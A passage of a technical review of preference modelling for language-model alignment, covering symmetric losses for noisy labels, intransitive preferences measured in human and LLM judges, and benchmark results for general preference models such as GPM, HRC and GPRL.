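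Asymmetric thresholds can capture an effect of position. With thresholds at −1 and 2, for example, the first of two equally good responses wins 12% of the time and the second wins 27%. These thresholds are equivalent to symmetric thresholds of ±1.5 combined with a penalty of 0.5 for being listed first. The penalty could come from the order on the screen, the wording of the scale, or a habit of listing one model's responses first. If the dataset lists each pair in random order, regardless of the order raters saw, there is no systematic asymmetry for independent thresholds to fit.

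The experiments compared the two versions on three language models, two datasets with seven grades, and two benchmarks. Symmetric thresholds had the higher overall score in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 3.5 percentage points on average across all 12. *Beyond Binary Preferences* takes this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. But the asymmetric version can learn symmetric thresholds if those fit the data best, and it has only three more parameters, in models with billions, which should hardly change a reward model's accuracy. The gap may come more from differences between training runs, since each configuration used one random seed. Comparing the learned thresholds directly would be a better test of symmetry.

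The evidence for modelling the grades is stronger. On 448 held-out examples, the symmetric model predicted the grade to within one level 72.5% of the time. The best of three older methods reached 48.7% when the researchers fitted thresholds to its scores afterwards. The paper also reports that the average score gap on misranked pairs was 3.83 with ordinary Bradley-Terry training and 0.50 with the ordinal method. This comparison is less informative because the ordinal method penalises large thresholds, which also shrinks its scores.

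### Losses that tolerate flipped labels

In the simplest kind of label noise, each label flips with the same probability ε, below one half. The recorded probability P̃ then satisfies

P̃(y ≻ y') − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(P(y ≻ y') − 1/2).

Flipping preference labels at random, at the same rate below one half for every pair, preserves complementarity and shrinks every margin by the same factor. It also preserves cycles and leaves the Nash policy unchanged when there is no penalty. With a penalty, the flips act like a stronger penalty for departing from the reference policy.

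The Bradley-Terry model no longer holds when labels flip at random. If 20% of labels flip, the probabilities in the earlier chain fall from 0.8, 0.8 and 0.941 to 0.68, 0.68 and 0.765, but a Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two would predict 0.819 for the third. The recorded probabilities still follow from score differences, through the link ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d), where ε is the flip rate and d is the score difference.

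For a symmetric loss, ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K at every margin m. One example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−m), for which K is 1. A flipped label changes m to −m, so the average loss with flips is

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK.

Label flips therefore rescale the loss and add a constant, so the reward model that is best with noisy labels is also best with clean ones. With the logistic loss, they instead add εm, which favours smaller margins.

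When comparisons are evenly spread, the logistic loss still ranks items by average win rate, and uniform label flips don't change that ranking because they shrink all the centred win rates by the same factor. In practice, symmetric losses probably help because of how they treat individual labels. If a label contradicts the model by a margin of 4, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.98 for the logistic loss and 0.018 for the sigmoid loss. The logistic loss therefore pushes a large network much harder to memorise incorrect labels.

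### From asymmetric noise to symmetric noise

In *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present SymPO, which applies symmetric losses to the difference in DPO's implicit rewards. They claim that SymPO also handles asymmetric noise. Their preprint, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, gives the argument, allowing one error rate, ε₁, when the first-listed response truly wins and another, ε₂, when the second does.

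1. The model's score for a pair is a difference of rewards, so it changes sign when the responses swap.
2. Swapping a pair and its label together therefore leaves the loss unchanged.
3. We can imagine swapping each pair with probability 1/2. Each position then wins half the time.
4. If the first-listed response truly won a fraction q of the original comparisons, the error rate is now qε₁ + (1 − q)ε₂ whichever position wins.
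5. The noise now looks symmetric, so the result for symmetric losses applies.

None of these steps uses Bradley-Terry. The first requires only an antisymmetric score, which GPM would also supply.

However, the last step does not follow, because the swap equalises the error rates only on average over the dataset, while the result for symmetric losses requires the same rate for every pair and either winner. Suppose raters prefer y to y' with probability 0.3 and the dataset always lists y first. Let ε₁ be zero and ε₂ be 0.45, so that 45% of the wins for y' become wins for y. The recorded probability for y is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.615, which reverses the majority. Swapping the pair afterwards changes where y appears but not how often it wins, and no loss function can recover the true majority from these labels alone.

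The reduction is exact if the order was random when the errors occurred. Half the time y' comes first, and then none of its wins flip, but 45% of y's wins do. Over both orders, y wins 39% of the time, as it would with a uniform flip rate of 22.5%. The noise is symmetric because the order was randomised during annotation, as in the averaging above, not because of the imagined swap.

The preprint's motivating example is an annotator who favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. Randomising the order of the responses would not remove this bias, because it depends on which model wrote a response rather than on the response's position. Preferences recorded with this bias are still complementary.

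### What rank preservation guarantees

The preprint calls a learned reward rank-preserving if it correctly orders any two responses whose true rewards differ. It proves that maximising such a reward with a KL penalty gives a policy with a higher average true reward than the reference policy. However, the gain may be tiny, and the policy may be far from the best available. Symmetric losses also cannot recover preference probabilities, so the sizes of the gaps between learned scores are not meaningful.

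To show that training produces a rank-preserving reward, the preprint assumes that every pair of responses can appear in the data and that a majority prefers y to y' exactly when y has the higher true reward. The second assumption is weaker than Bradley-Terry because it doesn't restrict the size of the majorities, but it still rules out cycles. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and, most narrowly, C to A. If the three pairs are compared equally often, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the scores rank the responses A, B, C, which contradicts the majority for C over A. Uniform label flips don't change this ranking, so the loss still tolerates noise when preferences are cyclic, even though there is no true ranking to preserve.

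The theorem also fails for the unhinged loss, 1 − m, which it is meant to cover. This loss is symmetric and pushes the winner's and loser's scores apart with a constant force of 1, so it is equivalent to using equal and opposite targets (meaning 3). When comparisons are evenly spread, its average push follows the centred win rates. In Xing's example, a majority prefers D to E, but E has the better average win rate, so training from equal scores raises E faster. The loss has no minimum, so further training never corrects the order.

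### How SymPO performed

The preprint first tested reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, with Bradley-Terry labels that favoured the larger digit. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 58.3% for the logistic loss, 61.6% for the unhinged loss, 68.8% for the sigmoid loss and 70.8% for the ramp loss, another symmetric loss. With no flips, the unhinged loss had the lowest accuracy of the five losses tested, 77.7% against 89.8% for the logistic loss.

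The language model tests used Llama-3.2 3B and two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged how often each trained model's response was more helpful than a reference response. ROPO, an earlier method for noisy labels, uses a weighted mix of the logistic and sigmoid losses. The preprint tested this loss but no other part of ROPO.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
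|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 and 5.2 points. It was already ahead by 1.3 and 3.0 points without added flips, so more than half of its lead came from something other than the added flips, possibly including errors already in the datasets. A DPO variant that corrects for flips did no better than plain DPO, even though it was given the true flip rate. All the added noise was symmetric, so these experiments don't test the claim about asymmetric noise.

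### Noise models that rely on Bradley-Terry

Other methods build the flips into the preference model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that labels flip at a rate η and replace the logistic loss with

−log [(eᵐ + a) / (eᵐ + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η).

Apart from a constant, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with the link η + (1 − 2η)σ(m). Like the sigmoid loss, it has a small gradient on labels that strongly contradict the model. Developers rarely know η, so Wang and colleagues tune a as a hyperparameter. They argue that setting a too high does no harm.

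That claim assumes that the true preference for the better response is always 100%, so any disagreement is noise. Suppose instead that 80% of raters prefer y and no labels flip. With η set to 0.2, the loss can match the 80% only by making the score gap infinite, because it treats the minority's honest choices as errors. Unanimous raters with 20% of labels flipped would produce the same data, so no loss can distinguish the two cases from this pair alone.

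Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. A small model predicts the rate from the responses' lengths, how predictable their text is, and their implicit rewards. Swapping the two responses does not change these features, so the predicted rate does not depend on which response is truly preferred. If the rate exceeds one half, training can reverse the recorded label.

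Such flips preserve complementarity, and they preserve every majority as long as the flip rate stays below one half. But they shrink some margins more than others, like uneven attention in Xing's model, so a shared score may no longer fit. Xu and colleagues separate the flips from the preferences by assuming that the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. A general preference model does not make that assumption, so a recorded probability of 0.6 could be a true 0.6 with no flips or a true 0.9 with 37.5% of labels flipped, and complementarity holds in both cases.

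## Evidence from human and AI judgments

These distinctions matter more the further real comparisons depart from the Bradley-Terry model. They can depart in three ways, and measuring one is a poor way to estimate the others.

- Preferences can form a cycle, as in the running example (0.8 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A), where the best-fitting scores were off by 0.2 on every pair and got one majority wrong.
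- Preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity without a cycle. Suppose the first two probabilities stay the same but raters prefer A to C with probability 0.65. The ranking is clear, but the last figure should be at least 0.8. The best-fitting scores now mispredict every pair by 0.11 and get every majority right.
- Choices can depend on which response comes first.

It also matters whether the data come from one judge or many. A consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a pool of people who each rank consistently, the probabilities of these three preferences add up to at most 2. All three can still exceed one half, which produces a cycle, as in the earlier example with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%. In the running example the probabilities add up to 2.1, so pooling alone can't explain the cycle, and at least one in ten sets of three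 choices must itself be a cycle.

### A test on seven language models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one set of scores can explain a language model's choices. They used seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. In four tasks with 50 items each, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine experiment), the more populous of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

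Each model repeatedly judged all 1,225 pairs in a task, under four prompt wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels. The data for each model are therefore its own repeated answers, not answers pooled from different people.

The test works as follows.

1. Rank the items by their average win rate.
2. For every three items i, j and k, from highest to lowest, compute how far P(i ≻ k) falls short of the larger of P(i ≻ j) and P(j ≻ k). The shortfall is zero if P(i ≻ k) is at least as large.
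3. Average the shortfalls over all triples.
4. Fit a null model in which the preference probability is a non-decreasing function of the gap between two items' average win rates. The function can have any shape.
5. Simulate 1,000 datasets from the null model and compare their average shortfalls with the real one.

In nearly all cases, the real shortfall was larger than the null model predicts. Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test separately for each combination of prompt wording and order. The median excess was typically 3 percentage points, ranging from 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 on cities to 9.2 for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine. All of these tests were significant at the 5% level, and most reached the smallest p-value that 1,000 simulations allow.

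An average excess of 3 points could come from small shortfalls in every triple or large ones in a few, and it doesn't show how many cycles there are. The cycle in the running example adds a shortfall of 0.4 if A has the highest average win rate and B the second highest. It adds nothing if A is highest and C is second, because the formula then compares P(A ≻ B) = 0.8 with two smaller numbers. Chawla and colleagues do show individual cycles. For example, GPT-OSS would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

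They conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the results. This is somewhat stronger than the test supports, because the null model doesn't include every Bradley-Terry model. For example, with scores of 7, 3, 0 and 0, the first item beats the second more often (98%) than the second beats the third (95%), but the first pair has the smaller gap in average win rates (0.35 against 0.46). I don't expect this to overturn the result, since a true Bradley-Terry judge violates strong stochastic transitivity only through sampling noise.

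The control for order bias is a more serious problem. Each fixed-order condition puts the item with the lower dataset number either always first or always second. Suppose a model follows Bradley-Terry with scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 for A, B and C, but adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever item comes first. If A always precedes B and C, and B always precedes C, the model picks A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% of the time, and C over A 65% of the time, so fixing the order has created a cycle.

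The main test avoids this by combining both orders equally, but it also combines the four prompts, which could elicit different rankings. Averaging the two orders within each prompt would deal with both problems. Chawla and colleagues describe an order-averaged version of the data but don't report its results separately, or how much order alone changes the models' choices.

### What multiple orderings add

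Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several internally consistent orderings, as if a different voter replied each time. Their model picks ordering k with probability π_k and then chooses i over j with probability

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk).

Here θ_ik is item i's score in ordering k, and α_k is the probability that a choice is a coin flip rather than a judgment. Each component satisfies complementarity and has a shared score, but the mixture can produce cycles. The mixture can have up to five orderings, and the effective number of orderings summarises their weights. It is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally.

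The table gives the excess shortfall in percentage points, with the effective number of orderings in brackets.

| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 (1.6) | 7.8 (4.9) | 1.7 (3.0) | 2.1 (4.1) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 (2.0) | 2.6 (3.9) | 1.7 (2.2) | 1.9 (2.0) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 (1.0) | 8.6 (1.9) | 2.4 (1.0) | 4.1 (1.0) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 (3.1) | 3.3 (1.0) | 1.1 (1.0) | 3.1 (1.0) |
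| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 (3.5) | 9.2 (2.4) | 6.3 (4.9) | 7.7 (1.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 (1.9) | 3.9 (2.8) | 3.0 (3.0) | 5.5 (4.5) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 (1.0) | 8.6 (2.9) | 0.02 (1.1) | – (3.0) |

The number of orderings in the fit does not consistently rise with the excess. In eight cases the fit uses a single ordering although the excess is between 1.1 and 7.7 points, so multiple orderings can't explain the excess there. Order bias could, because it would produce violations within each fixed presentation order that shrink when the mixture model combines the orders. Four of the fits also converged poorly, and simulations showed that the method recovers five orderings less reliably than fewer.

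When Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture predicted them as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. They also compared the mixture with a single ordering plus coin flips, which separates the benefit of extra orderings from the benefit of modelling noise. But they didn't compare it with a model that represents cycles directly, such as GPM, and they acknowledge that errors shared between items could look like multiple orderings.

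The city task is useful because it has a right answer. Denver is 19th among US cities, but DeepSeek-R1 places it 41st in its dominant ordering and third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. The multiple orderings here reflect confusion about particular facts, not competing values. The paper gives two rates of transitivity violations for this model on cities, 5.7% and 42%, without reconciling them, so the excess shortfalls are more reliable evidence.

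### People, AI judges and ratings

Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to existing human votes from the Moral Machine. The largest ordering, with a weight of 59%, favors children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favors doctors, executives and others of high status, and a third has the remaining 15%. The votes come from many people, so the orderings may belong to different individuals who are each consistent. The result supports the idea that a single score averages over disagreement, but it is not evidence that any person has cyclic preferences.

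Xing's estimate of how much accuracy a single score loses on Chatbot Arena also uses pooled votes. The loss corresponds to a typical error of at most about 3 percentage points when preferences are near even, so Bradley-Terry is a good approximation for average votes between models. Cycles among responses to the same prompt could still be common but average out across prompts.

AI judges often compare every model with one fixed baseline, which works only if the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking. Chawla and colleagues cite 2025 work by Xu, Ruis, Rocktäschel and Kirk, who found that the ranking depends on the baseline when AI judges are intransitive. In the running example, C wins 60% against A and B wins only 20%, so C looks best when A is the baseline. A looks best when B is the baseline, and B looks best when C is. Because each judge is a single model, the intransitivity can't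 come from pooling different people's judgments, although it could still come from varying prompts or orders.

Ratings can put players in the right order and still misjudge how often each one wins. The Elo system, used in chess, updates scores after each game and normally has the same logistic form as Bradley-Terry. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on Elo's limitations by Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, which describes real-world games as "transitive, not additive" in its title. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.7. The best-fitting scores give probabilities of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.76, so the ranking is right but each probability is off by 0.06. That error would matter less for a leaderboard than for a training method that relies on the sizes of score gaps.

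### General models on constructed cycles

If preferences contain cycles, a model that can represent cycles should predict those preferences better. Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. In one such cycle, A might rank above B for honesty, B above C for helpfulness, and C above A for honesty. The four resulting datasets have between 216 and 363 examples each.

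In the version of the paper published at ICML 2025, GPM reached 100% accuracy on all four. A Bradley-Terry reward model with the same base model, Gemma-2B, reached 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Any set of scores can order at most two of the three pairs in a cycle correctly, or 66.7%, so three of the four Bradley-Terry results were close to the maximum, though Zhang and colleagues compare them to random guessing.

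This experiment isolates the ability to represent cycles, because no scalar model of any size could exceed 66.7% accuracy. It is weaker evidence of generalisation, because training ran for 50 passes over a few hundred examples and the test used different pairs from the same dataset. The cycles are also artificial, since the criterion changes from pair to pair. The three preference probabilities in each cycle add up to 3, which no pool of consistent raters could produce.

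Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beats all three members of the cycle. GPM and HRC (which adds a scalar reward to GPM's score) both learned to prefer this response first, which brought accuracy to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. Even with only one plane, HRC finished the first stage sooner and reached higher final accuracy than a GPM with two planes, so the benefit of the explicit reward doesn't seem to come only from adding dimensions.

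### Benchmarks without cycles

RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses to a prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained GPM and Bradley-Terry models on the same collection of about 80,000 pairs. With Gemma-2B, GPM's best average was 82.3%, against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry, a lead of 7.4 points. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, GPM's best average was 91.9%, against 90.6% for Bradley-Terry, a lead of 1.3 points.

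These gains can't come from representing cycles in the test data. Each item has one better and one worse response, so a scalar model could in principle answer every item correctly. GPM might still benefit from not having to fit cyclic training pairs with a single score, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effects of having more outputs or a different training scale.

Zhang and colleagues' ablations give limited evidence about the source of GPM's lead over Bradley-Terry. With Gemma-2B, all 16 GPM variants scored at least 80.2%, including those without the prompt-dependent weights, so those weights don't explain the lead. With Llama, the 16 variants ranged from 90.2% to 91.9%, and three scored below Bradley-Terry. That spread is larger than GPM's lead, and the headline figures use the embedding size that scored best on the benchmark.

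Huang and colleagues tested the same kinds of model on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the best of four responses.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best GPM | Best HRC | HRC's lead over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% | 1.23 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% | 0.85 points |

GPM's large lead with Gemma-2B almost disappears here, and its lead with Llama is gone. This suggests that the 7.4 points don't measure a general benefit, though it isn't a failed replication, because the benchmark and training setup both differ.

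HRC's lead is small compared with the effect of design details. With Llama and two planes, removing the unit-length constraint on embeddings raised HRC's average from 70.67% to 71.25%, above the best figure in the table. Huang and colleagues also emphasise the Ties category, where several answers are equally good. HRC with Llama scored 74.51% there, against 73.53% for the baselines. All the Ties scores are multiples of 1/102, so this lead amounts to one prompt.

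### Results after policy training

A better preference model should also produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with SPPO and with General Preference Optimization (GPO), their variant that uses log-odds instead of win rates. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The size in the table refers to the preference model.

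| Method and size | Bradley-Terry, raw | GPM, raw | Bradley-Terry, length-controlled | GPM, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| GPO, 2B | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO, 8B | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

GPM has a higher raw win rate than Bradley-Terry in every row, but a lower one once the benchmark corrects for length. Its policies wrote longer answers, 65% longer in the last row. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may score comprehensive answers higher, which the correction penalises. When they normalised the training objective by length, the length-controlled win rates after one round were practically equal, at 45.55% for GPM and 45.51% for Bradley-Terry, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. I don't think these results show a benefit from representing cyclic preferences.

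Huang and colleagues report larger gains for HRC with a new training schedule, DSPPO. With Gemma-2B as the preference model, the resulting policy had a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry and 42.1% for GPM, both trained with ordinary SPPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, HRC with DSPPO had a length-controlled win rate of 44.75%, and the schedule accounted for 1.75 points of that.

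That schedule reduces the role of cycles. In round t it multiplies the reward part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The reward part starts at twice its normal weight, while the cyclic part has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. This schedule produced the best policy, but the gain could come from the stronger reward signal early in training.

General preference reinforcement learning (GPRL), Umer and colleagues' method that normalises each of GPM's planes separately, has the largest margin. Starting from Llama-3-8B, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. That was 14.6 points above GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size, which reached 41.9%. SimPO, the best of the other baselines, reached 44.7%. GPRL also beat GRPO on MT-Bench, by 8.33 to 7.69, and on WildBench, by 37.98 to 35.41.

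The comparison with GRPO uses the third epoch, although Umer and colleagues note that GRPO peaked earlier and then declined. GPRL also has a controller that adjusts the plane weights and the KL penalty when one plane starts to dominate. Without the controller, GPRL would still have led by about 10.9 points.

Most of the gain came from adding planes. GPRL scored 44.2% with one plane and 56.5% with three. One plane can already represent a cycle, as the example of A, B and C on a circle showed, although Umer and colleagues treat the one-plane version as equivalent to a scalar reward. The 12.3-point difference therefore measures the benefit of extra dimensions and of normalising them separately. Replacing the separate normalisation with a global one lowered the score by about 4 points. A fairer test of cycles would give a transitive model the same number of outputs, normalise them in the same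 way, and train both models on data with a known rate of cycles.

### Symmetric and asymmetric rewards

None of these experiments compares symmetric with asymmetric rewards while also varying the preference model. Zhang, Huang and Umer and their colleagues all vary the preference model, but their training signals stay centred, including in GPO, which uses antisymmetric scores and sets the normalising term to zero. The earlier experiments with SymPO and with ordinal thresholds vary the symmetry of the loss or the thresholds but always use a difference of two scores.

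A direct test would need at least four training runs to cover equal and unequal targets from both Bradley-Terry and GPM. It would also need a fixed dataset, because the difference cancels on the policy's own samples.
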